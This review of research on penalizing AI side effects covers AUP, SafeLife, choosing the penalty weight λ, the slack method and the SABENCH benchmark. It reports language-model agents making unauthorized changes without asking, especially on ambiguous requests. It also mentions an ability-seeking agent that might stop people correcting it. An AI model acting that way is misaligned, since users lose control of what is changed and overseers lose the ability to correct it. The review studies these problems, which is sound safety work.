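Turner and colleagues also tried a simpler penalty on every cell that differed from the starting state. In the red-cell task and the one with more green cells, the agent caused fewer side effects with this penalty than with AUP but earned less reward. When yellow cells appeared at random, it wandered and usually earned nothing. AUP still worked in that task because it hardly penalizes changes that are easy to reverse, such as moving a crate.

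The figures vary with the test. In a separate comparison of settings on the first task, AUP's default settings left just over half of the side effects instead of 28%. The researchers also tested the agents on the levels they had trained on. When every episode used a new level, side effects tended to rise, although AUP still caused fewer than the unpenalized agent. Adding auxiliary goals had helped in the small gridworlds but made the results worse in SafeLife, and Turner and colleagues could not explain why.

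SafeLife shows that a designer can reduce side effects substantially without saying what is valuable. Turner and colleagues suspect the reason is the same as in the gridworlds, where protecting one goal often protected others. But the game's score treats any disturbance of the green cells as harm, so the agent never faces the choice in the chemical plant example between a small harmful change and a large harmless one. It also never has the chance to make an improvement that nobody asked for.

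### What does the penalty weight mean?

Even with a good deviation measure, the designer still has to choose λ. Lindner and colleagues give three ways to understand it.

One way to interpret λ is as a conversion between units. If the chemical plant's reward is in dollars and its impact is in kilograms, λ is in dollars per kilogram. Relative reachability and AUP need less conversion because they already measure utility, but the right λ still depends on the scale of the reward. Turner and colleagues proved in the original AUP paper that if a designer multiplies the reward by a constant, they have to multiply λ by the same constant to keep the agent's behavior unchanged.

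That paper also made λ easier to interpret by dividing the penalty by the agent's total ability to achieve the auxiliary goals if it does nothing. In most of its gridworlds, reaching the goal earns 1 and ends the episode, so the agent loses all of that ability. The ratio is then 1 and the net reward is 1 − λ, so the agent never finishes the task if λ is above 1. The SafeLife paper dropped the division, so its final weight of 0.1 can't be compared with the 0.67 used in the gridworlds.

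λ also has a Bayesian interpretation. The penalty encodes a prior belief, which here is that the world is best left roughly as it is, and λ sets how far the specified reward can move the agent away from that belief. Turner and colleagues had said something similar, describing λ loosely as the designer's belief about how badly the reward might be misspecified. A designer who distrusts the reward should choose a high λ.

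The remaining interpretation of λ comes from constrained optimization. Suppose the designer wants as much reward as possible with an impact of at most 5. A Lagrange multiplier is a penalty per unit of impact, set so that an agent free to exceed the limit gains nothing by doing so. Lindner and colleagues suggest that designers could use λ this way to communicate constraints, which are a natural way to express many safety requirements.

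### Why tuning can fail

None of these interpretations gives a value for λ, so designers often start with a high λ, at which the agent does nothing, and lower it until the agent does what they want. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, warned that this may not be safe. A designer might take a million steps through the range where the agent does nothing, then skip the safe range and reach the dangerous one in the next step. Lindner and colleagues repeat the warning and add that other common tuning methods have the same problem.

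Suppose an agent has a safe plan with a reward of 8 and an impact of 4, and a dangerous plan with a reward of 11 and an impact of 6. Doing nothing has a reward and an impact of 0. The safe plan beats inaction if 8 − 4λ > 0, so λ must be below 2. It beats the dangerous plan if 8 − 4λ > 11 − 6λ, so λ must be above 1.5. A designer who starts at 10 and keeps halving λ gets 5, 2.5 and then 1.25, and misses the range between 1.5 and 2.

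| λ | Safe plan | Dangerous plan | Inaction | The agent chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | −2 | −4 | 0 | Inaction |
| 1.75 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | Safe plan |
| 1.25 | 3 | 3.5 | 0 | Dangerous plan |

The eight weights that Krakovna and colleagues tried in their gridworlds would miss it too, because they include 1 and 3 but nothing in between. Smaller steps would find the range here, but the designer can't know in advance how small they need to be. A step that is too large does no harm in a simulator, but in the real world the designer may discover the mistake only when the agent carries out the dangerous plan.

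Sometimes there is no safe range to find. Call the safe plan's reward and impact r_s and i_s, and the dangerous plan's r_d and i_d, where the dangerous plan has more of both. The safe plan wins only if

(r_d − r_s) / (i_d − i_s) < λ < r_s / i_s

Some λ satisfies this only if the left side is smaller than the right, which simplifies to r_d / i_d < r_s / i_s. If the dangerous plan earns at least as much reward per unit of impact as the safe one, no λ makes the agent choose the safe plan. For example, if the dangerous plan's reward rises from 11 to 13, it earns about 2.17 per unit of impact, against the safe plan's 2. The safe plan then beats the dangerous plan only if λ is above 2.5, but beats inaction only if λ is below 2, so as λ falls, the agent switches directly from doing nothing to the dangerous plan.

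In the chemical plant example, the measure ranked the two reactions in the wrong order. Here it correctly gives the dangerous plan the higher impact, but no value of λ makes the agent choose the safe plan. A limit of 5 on impact would, so the Lagrange interpretation, in which some λ has the same effect as the limit, fails in this case. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) makes the general point that some of the best compromises between two objectives don't score highest under any linear weighting.

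A designer could make the penalty grow faster than the impact. If the penalty is λ times the square of the impact, the plans score 8 − 16λ and 13 − 36λ, and any λ between 0.25 and 0.5 produces the safe plan. A designer could also replace λ with a limit on how much task reward the agent may give up, as in the slack method in the 2020 survey. Both methods still require the designer to choose a number.

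Armstrong and Levinstein worried more deeply that any useful act might have a large impact. If people notice that an AI has done something, the news alone could affect economic policy or the future of AI. They therefore looked for ways to exempt the intended effect from the penalty. In one of their examples, an asteroid is heading for Earth, and two AIs each calculate one coordinate for aiming a laser at it. The designers penalize each AI only for its impact in a world where the other is switched off. In that world the laser misses anyway, so giving the correct coordinate changes nothing. In fact both AIs are on, and together they deflect the asteroid. But the scheme fails if either AI can observe that the other is running.

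### How narrow is the range in practice?

The experiments are more encouraging than the worst case. In the original AUP paper, Turner and colleagues found that a designer could seemingly lower the penalty weight λ until the agent became effective, with less risk of deploying one that wasn't cautious enough. In SafeLife, they tried final weights of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 5. The agent worked well at 0.1, became more cautious at 0.5, and stopped moving at higher values. There was a usable range, but a weight ten times too high would have made the agent useless.

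They also had to change λ in the opposite direction from the usual advice. They raised it steadily from 0.001 during training, because an agent that is penalized heavily before it has learned the task learns to do nothing. The penalty therefore does almost nothing to prevent side effects early in training, which is acceptable in a game but not for a robot learning in someone's house.

Naiff and Goel point out that lowering λ is safe only if the agent passes smoothly from ineffective to dangerous, with a range of λ in between where it is both safe and effective. They consider the problem open even if the designer has the correct measure of impact. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, instead adjust λ while the agent is in use, which can keep the rate of observed violations near a level the designer chooses.

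### Deriving the weight from a later correction

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, asked what problem a penalty on side effects is the solution to. In their model, an agent starts out uncertain about the true reward function and knows only how likely each candidate is. At every step there is a fixed probability p that a human reveals the true one, and from then on the agent pursues it. Until then, the agent does best by maximizing

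R̄(s_t) − p / (1 − p) · E[V_R(b_t) − V_R(s_t)]

Here R̄ is the average of the candidate rewards, V_R is how much of candidate R the agent could obtain from a given state, and E averages over the candidates. The expression has the form of an impact regularizer, with p / (1 − p) in place of λ. If the human has a 10% chance of revealing the reward at each step, the weight is 0.1 / 0.9, or about 0.11, and if the chance is 50%, the weight is 1. An agent that expects to learn the reward sooner should therefore put more weight on staying able to pursue any of the candidate rewards.

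This gives λ a meaning that a designer could estimate, but unlike AUP, the formula has no absolute value, so the agent benefits from gaining ability. Turner and colleagues warn that an agent seeking more ability might prevent people from correcting it. Their model leaves this out, because the human's message arrives whatever the agent does. The baseline also has no effect on which policy is best, because the term V_R(b_t) is the same for every policy.

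They tested AUP against this standard in two small gridworlds, drawing 1,000 random reward functions and revealing each to the agent at step 10. In the gridworld where the agent could push a box into a corner, AUP did better than an unpenalized agent for 780 of the reward functions. In the one where the agent could bump into a person, AUP did better for only 493, and they were unsure why. They also acknowledged that the list of candidate rewards and their probabilities is hard to specify, which brings back the dilemma about values. They still called the choice of baseline and of which differences to count "more of an art than a science", and they had not derived any existing method from the model.

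### Penalties for language-model agents

Recent work on language models confirms that a penalty isn't enough without a reward for the task. Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, trained agents with penalties for specific bad actions that a program can detect, such as running a destructive command. When they trained a model to prove theorems using only a penalty and no reward for finishing a proof, its success rate fell to zero in all three runs. This is an extreme case of the inaction incentive, since removing the reward has the same effect as making λ enormous.

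Penalties worked much better alongside a reward for the outcome. On a benchmark of command-line tasks, agents trained with this combination committed 0.66 violations per episode, compared with 3.71 for agents trained on the outcome alone. The first group also took about three times as many productive actions, so it wasn't avoiding violations by doing less. But both groups solved only about a tenth of the tasks, so the result doesn't show how a more capable agent would behave.

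Li and Shi recommend penalizing only actions that a program can verify, and rewarding the agent for the correct alternative. This avoids deciding which changes to the world are bad in general, but somebody has to write the rules by hand. The penalties therefore miss whatever the designer didn't think of, which is what impact regularizers were supposed to cover.

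## What does the 2020 survey show that the 2021 critique does not?

The 2020 survey by Saisubramanian and colleagues deals mainly with side effects that nobody thought of in advance and that people discover only after deployment. They sort side effects by seven properties, because knowing which kind an agent causes helps in choosing a remedy. The table below applies all seven to their example of a car that splashes pedestrians, which they don't do for any single case.

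| Property | Possible values | A car that drives fast through puddles |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Mild to safety-critical | In between: bad enough to need fixing, but no reason to take the car off the road |
| Reversibility | Reversible or irreversible | Irreversible for the car, which can't dry anyone |
| Avoidability | Avoidable or unavoidable | Avoidable if the car can slow down or take a dry road |
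| Frequency | Common or rare | Rare over a whole year in a dry city, common on rainy days |
| Stochasticity | Deterministic or probabilistic | Close to deterministic at high speed |
| Observability | Full, partial or none | Partial: the car may detect the puddle and the pedestrian but not the splash |
| Exclusivity | Prevents the task or doesn't | Doesn't prevent it, since the car still arrives on time |

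Even with a camera pointed at the pedestrian, the car would lack the information that people dislike getting wet. Saisubramanian and colleagues therefore distinguish between observing an effect and recognizing it as undesirable. They also note that side effects are harder to identify at design time when the agent still completes its task.

They suspect that many side effects are about as severe as the splash. A car that fails to notice a construction worker's hand signals is a safety-critical case, and they expect developers to redesign the model and test it extensively before putting the car back on the road. They don't count how many side effects fall between these two cases, but they started a public collection of real incidents.

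### Why agents cause side effects

One challenge in the survey is that agents work from imprecise models. Designers can't foresee every side effect, a system may operate in places unlike those where its developers tested it, and people object to different side effects. In South Korea, a robot vacuum cleaner mistook the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor for dust and caught it. The problem emerged only once people in Asia were using the robots.

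Agents can learn from people what to avoid, but feedback is expensive and may be late or biased. People may also describe the world in terms that don't match the agent's.

An agent that knows about a side effect may still have to trade it off against the task. This is hard when the two are measured in different terms, such as minutes of travel and wet clothes. Lindner and colleagues describe the same difficulty when they treat λ as a conversion between units.

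### Five kinds of remedy

Developers can update the agent's model or policy. In inverse reward design, a 2017 method, the agent infers the intended reward by treating the designer's reward as evidence of it. The method doesn't scale to large problems, and a new reward function needs thorough testing before redeployment. A smaller update keeps the task reward unchanged and adds a learned penalty for the side effect.

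Developers can also restrict what the agent may change. In a method by Shun Zhang, Edmund Durfee and Satinder Singh, the agent treats every feature it is unsure about as locked and looks for a plan that changes none of them. If there is no such plan, it asks a person about a limited number of features, which it selects to keep its worst possible loss small. A later version detects when side effects are unavoidable and stops the agent, even if the user would accept some damage to get the job done.

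A third approach penalizes deviation from a baseline. The survey treats methods that preserve auxiliary goals or future tasks as separate from this approach, although relative reachability and AUP fit the same formula.

The remaining option is to change the environment instead of the agent, which Saisubramanian and colleagues call environment shaping. They tested it in 2022 with an agent that pushes a box across a grid and may dirty a rug or knock over a vase. A designer watches sample runs and chooses from 24 modifications, such as putting a protective sheet over the rug. The designer needed at most five sample runs to find a modification that prevented the side effects without altering the agent's plan. The agent needs no information about the rug, but the user has to be able to rearrange the room, and a permanent change could interfere with other tasks.

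### What the survey's comparison leaves uncovered

A table in the survey compares the side effects that ten methods can handle. All but two, relative reachability and future tasks, cover only deterministic side effects. Six are for frequent side effects, and none is specifically for rare ones. According to a note, the methods generally target effects that are significant but not safety-critical. Rare accidents that could kill someone are therefore among the least covered.

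The table describes each method's intended scope, not how well it works. It lists few restrictions for relative reachability, but Saisubramanian and colleagues say in the text that the method is hard to apply in anything more complex than a gridworld, as its inventors acknowledge.

The 2020 survey contains three further criticisms of baseline penalties. The results are sensitive to the deviation measure and especially to the baseline. The usual baselines do not reflect human preferences, so the penalty may apply to every side effect, including good ones. The penalty also depends on whether the agent's description of the world includes the things the agent damages.

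Lindner and colleagues agree with the survey about the baseline, the deviation measure and the need for human values, but they explain these problems in much more detail than the survey's few sentences. The survey also doesn't discuss offsetting or misleading rollouts. Its criticism about gridworlds applies less to AUP, which Turner and colleagues had already tested in SafeLife.

The survey's point about the agent's description of the world adds to the critique. In Lindner and colleagues' formula, s_t is the actual state of the world, but an agent can compare only its own descriptions of states. If a robot's description records only the positions of the robot and the box, it is the same whether the rug is clean or dirty. The dirt then adds nothing to the deviation d, so the robot receives no penalty for it under any baseline or any λ.

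### Limiting the loss of task reward

The survey's authors had an alternative of their own. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2020), in *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects*, do without a baseline and learn from feedback which actions are harmful. The agent collects feedback on some of its actions and trains a model to predict the penalty for the rest. It then chooses the policy with the lowest expected penalty, provided that the policy doesn't give up too much task reward. The most it may give up is called the slack, δ:

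minimize N(π) subject to V* − V(π) ≤ δ

Here π is a policy, N(π) is its expected penalty for side effects, V(π) is its expected task reward, and V* is the highest expected task reward of any policy.

*Mitigating the Negative Side Effects of Reasoning with Imperfect Models* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2020) applies the method to a car on a grid with puddles. A fast move costs 1 and a slow move costs 2. Driving fast through a puddle brings a penalty of 10 if a pedestrian is nearby and 5 otherwise. Suppose, for illustration, that the best route takes 20 moves and crosses three puddles, one of them beside a pedestrian. If we ignore discounting, the car behaves as follows.

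| Slack | What the car does | Driving cost | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Drives fast all the way | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | Slows down beside the pedestrian | 21 | 10 |
| 2 | Also slows down at one other puddle | 22 | 5 |
| 3 | Slows down at all three puddles | 23 | 0 |

An algorithm can calculate the smallest slack that avoids every side effect. It solves the task once as usual and once with the harmful actions disabled, then takes the difference in cost, here 23 − 20 = 3. If the task is impossible without those actions, the user has to choose the slack.

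In their 2022 article, Saisubramanian and colleagues tested the method on five layouts each of the puddle task and a box-pushing task, all on a 15-by-15 grid, and averaged the results over 100 trials. An oracle stood in for the person giving feedback. After 500 random queries, the agent caused much less damage, whether the oracle stated exact penalties or only approved or disapproved of actions. The agent needed relatively few examples when the oracle corrected it as it worked, but a real person would have to watch it constantly. Demonstrations were less reliable because they taught the agent nothing about situations the demonstrator never met.

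The slack needed to avoid all side effects was typically within 15% of the task's expected cost. In box-pushing layouts where no plan could avoid them, the researchers set the slack at 15%. They call the method effective in their results, but say in their discussion of limitations that it may not reduce unavoidable side effects by much.

They also compared the method with a modified version of the relative reachability penalty. The modified penalty did badly with a model of side effects learned from feedback, but sometimes came close to the best possible result with a perfect model. Saisubramanian and colleagues acknowledge that the original penalty rests on different assumptions, so this wasn't a direct test of Krakovna and colleagues' design.

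The slack method has the same weakness its authors found in baseline penalties. When they removed the floor surface from the box-pushing agent's description of the world, the agent became worse at avoiding side effects. The method also handles only damage that appears immediately after an action, so it isn't designed for cases such as a vase that breaks later because the agent left a door open. Choudhury, Saisubramanian and colleagues (2024), in *Minimizing Negative Side Effects in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, extended the approach to teams of agents, which the survey had listed as an open problem.

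### Is slack easier to set than λ?

Slack is easier to explain to a user, who can say how much longer a trip may take without deciding how many minutes of delay to accept for each pedestrian kept dry. It also works in some cases where no value of λ does. In the earlier example, the safe plan had a reward of 8 and the dangerous plan a reward of 13. Any slack of at least 5 but less than 13 makes the agent choose the safe plan, because the agent may give up the 5 points of reward this requires, but not the 13 it would lose by doing nothing.

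However, a fixed slack doesn't adjust to the amount of harm at stake. If the car passes ten pedestrians by puddles and has a slack of 1, it can slow down for only one of them. With a penalty weight, any λ above 0.1 would make it slow down for all ten, since each slow move lowers the task reward by 1 and avoids a penalty of 10λ.

Making the penalty larger doesn't solve this. If avoiding a side effect would reduce task performance by more than the slack allows, the agent causes it whether the penalty is 10 or 10 million. Saisubramanian and colleagues therefore call the method unsuitable for safety-critical effects, because it prioritizes the task.

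The agent may also use up its slack for very little benefit. In one example from the 2022 article, doubling the slack from 25% to 50% of the task's value reduces the penalty by only three units. The authors concede that choosing the right slack can be hard, and suggest showing users several solutions with different amounts of slack. Users could then weigh a longer trip against pedestrians getting wetter, but a designer could offer the same comparison using several values of λ.

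### Guarantees before first use

Learning from feedback after deployment is reasonable only if people can tolerate the agent's early mistakes. Schimpf and Fluri, who reviewed relative reachability, AUP and future tasks in 2022 as part of the AI Safety Camp research program, were concerned with advanced AI systems whose first mistake could be catastrophic. They wanted a method to provide safety guarantees before the agent first acts in the real world, to work when the agent can observe only part of an uncertain, chaotic world, and to allow beneficial actions with a large impact. They argued that none of the three methods meets these requirements, though they gave AUP partial credit on guarantees for its convergence proofs and its guidance on choosing how much impact to allow.

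They argue for guarantees because every agent has to act in the real world for a first time, and no simulation can prepare it for everything there. All three methods need a learning period before they can measure side effects properly. What an agent learns in a simulation may not hold in the real world, and an agent that learns in the real world can do damage before the protection works.

The difference from the survey is mostly in how severe the side effects are. A developer can correct a car after it splashes someone, but may not get a second chance after a catastrophe. A guarantee against catastrophe is a demanding standard, though, and Schimpf and Fluri acknowledge that machine learning in general lacks such guarantees.

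The requirement to allow large beneficial actions is more controversial. Schimpf and Fluri have in mind an AI that takes drastic action to stop another, dangerous AI. But AUP is designed to discourage large gains in ability, partly so that an agent won't resist shutdown.

They also found a flaw in the future tasks method, which gives the agent a bonus only for goals that an imaginary agent starting from the baseline could reach too. Suppose the real agent stops a hostile AI that would otherwise destroy the world. In the simulated baseline, nobody intervenes and the world is destroyed, so the imaginary agent can't reach any goal. The bonus is then zero whatever the real agent does, so the method no longer discourages it from causing damage. The crash in the highway example caused the same problem.

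Schimpf and Fluri ran no experiments. The flaw in the future tasks method follows from how it defines the bonus, but their broader claims about uncertainty need testing. They say that errors accumulate until the methods can't compute delayed effects properly. But in SafeLife, AUP reduced side effects even when yellow cells appeared at random, so it can cope with at least some unpredictability.

### A list of permitted changes

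For language-model agents that do office work, developers can replace the baseline with a list of changes the agent is allowed to make. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduced SABENCH, a benchmark of 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task has its own list of authorized changes. A program checks the agent's actions and flags every change that is neither on the list nor necessary bookkeeping. It doesn't have to simulate what would have happened without the agent, because it can read the agent's changes from the record of actions.

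Forty-five of the requests are ambiguous. In one, the user asks the agent to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email, but two messages match. The agent is instructed to ask when a request is ambiguous, and any change it makes before asking counts as unauthorized. In Zhang, Durfee and Singh's method, the agent similarly asks a person before it changes a locked feature.

The researchers ran 11 models once on each task, and 15.2% of the 2,211 runs included an unauthorized change. The rate was 38.8% on ambiguous requests and 8.4% on the rest.

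| Model | Runs with unauthorized changes | Rate on ambiguous requests |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.5% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.5% | 26.7% |
| GLM-5 | 11.9% | 28.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.4% | 37.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12.4% | 40.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.4% | 31.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 17.4% | 33.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 18.4% | 37.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.9% | 48.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 23.9% | 62.2% |
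| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 25.9% | 60.0% |

Several of these models now have successors. The paper also reports unauthorized changes in 12.8% of successful runs, but ambiguous tasks have no goal conditions and so automatically count as successful. Excluding those tasks, the figure is 4.1%.

SABENCH counts actions the agent wasn't permitted to take, whether or not they do harm. An unrequested comment on an internal ticket counts as a violation, just as an email to the wrong customer does. SABENCH doesn't count authorized changes that do harm. The overall rate falls to 7.6% if only changes visible outside the office are counted. People also disagree about what a request permits. Three human reviewers considered 13 of the ambiguous tasks and agreed that the agent should have asked for clarification in 10 of them.

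A list of permitted changes forbids everything not on it, so it covers side effects that nobody foresaw, which a list of forbidden actions does not. It also rules out improvements that nobody thought to authorize, and each task needs a new list. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's written rules for its models, tells them to agree with the user on acceptable side effects, minimize side effects and prefer actions that are easy to reverse.

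Asking for permission also has a drawback. In a test on 115 tasks, the SABENCH researchers told three of the models to confirm changes before making them. Unauthorized changes fell by 52% to 71%, but the share of tasks completed fell by 13 to 17 percentage points.
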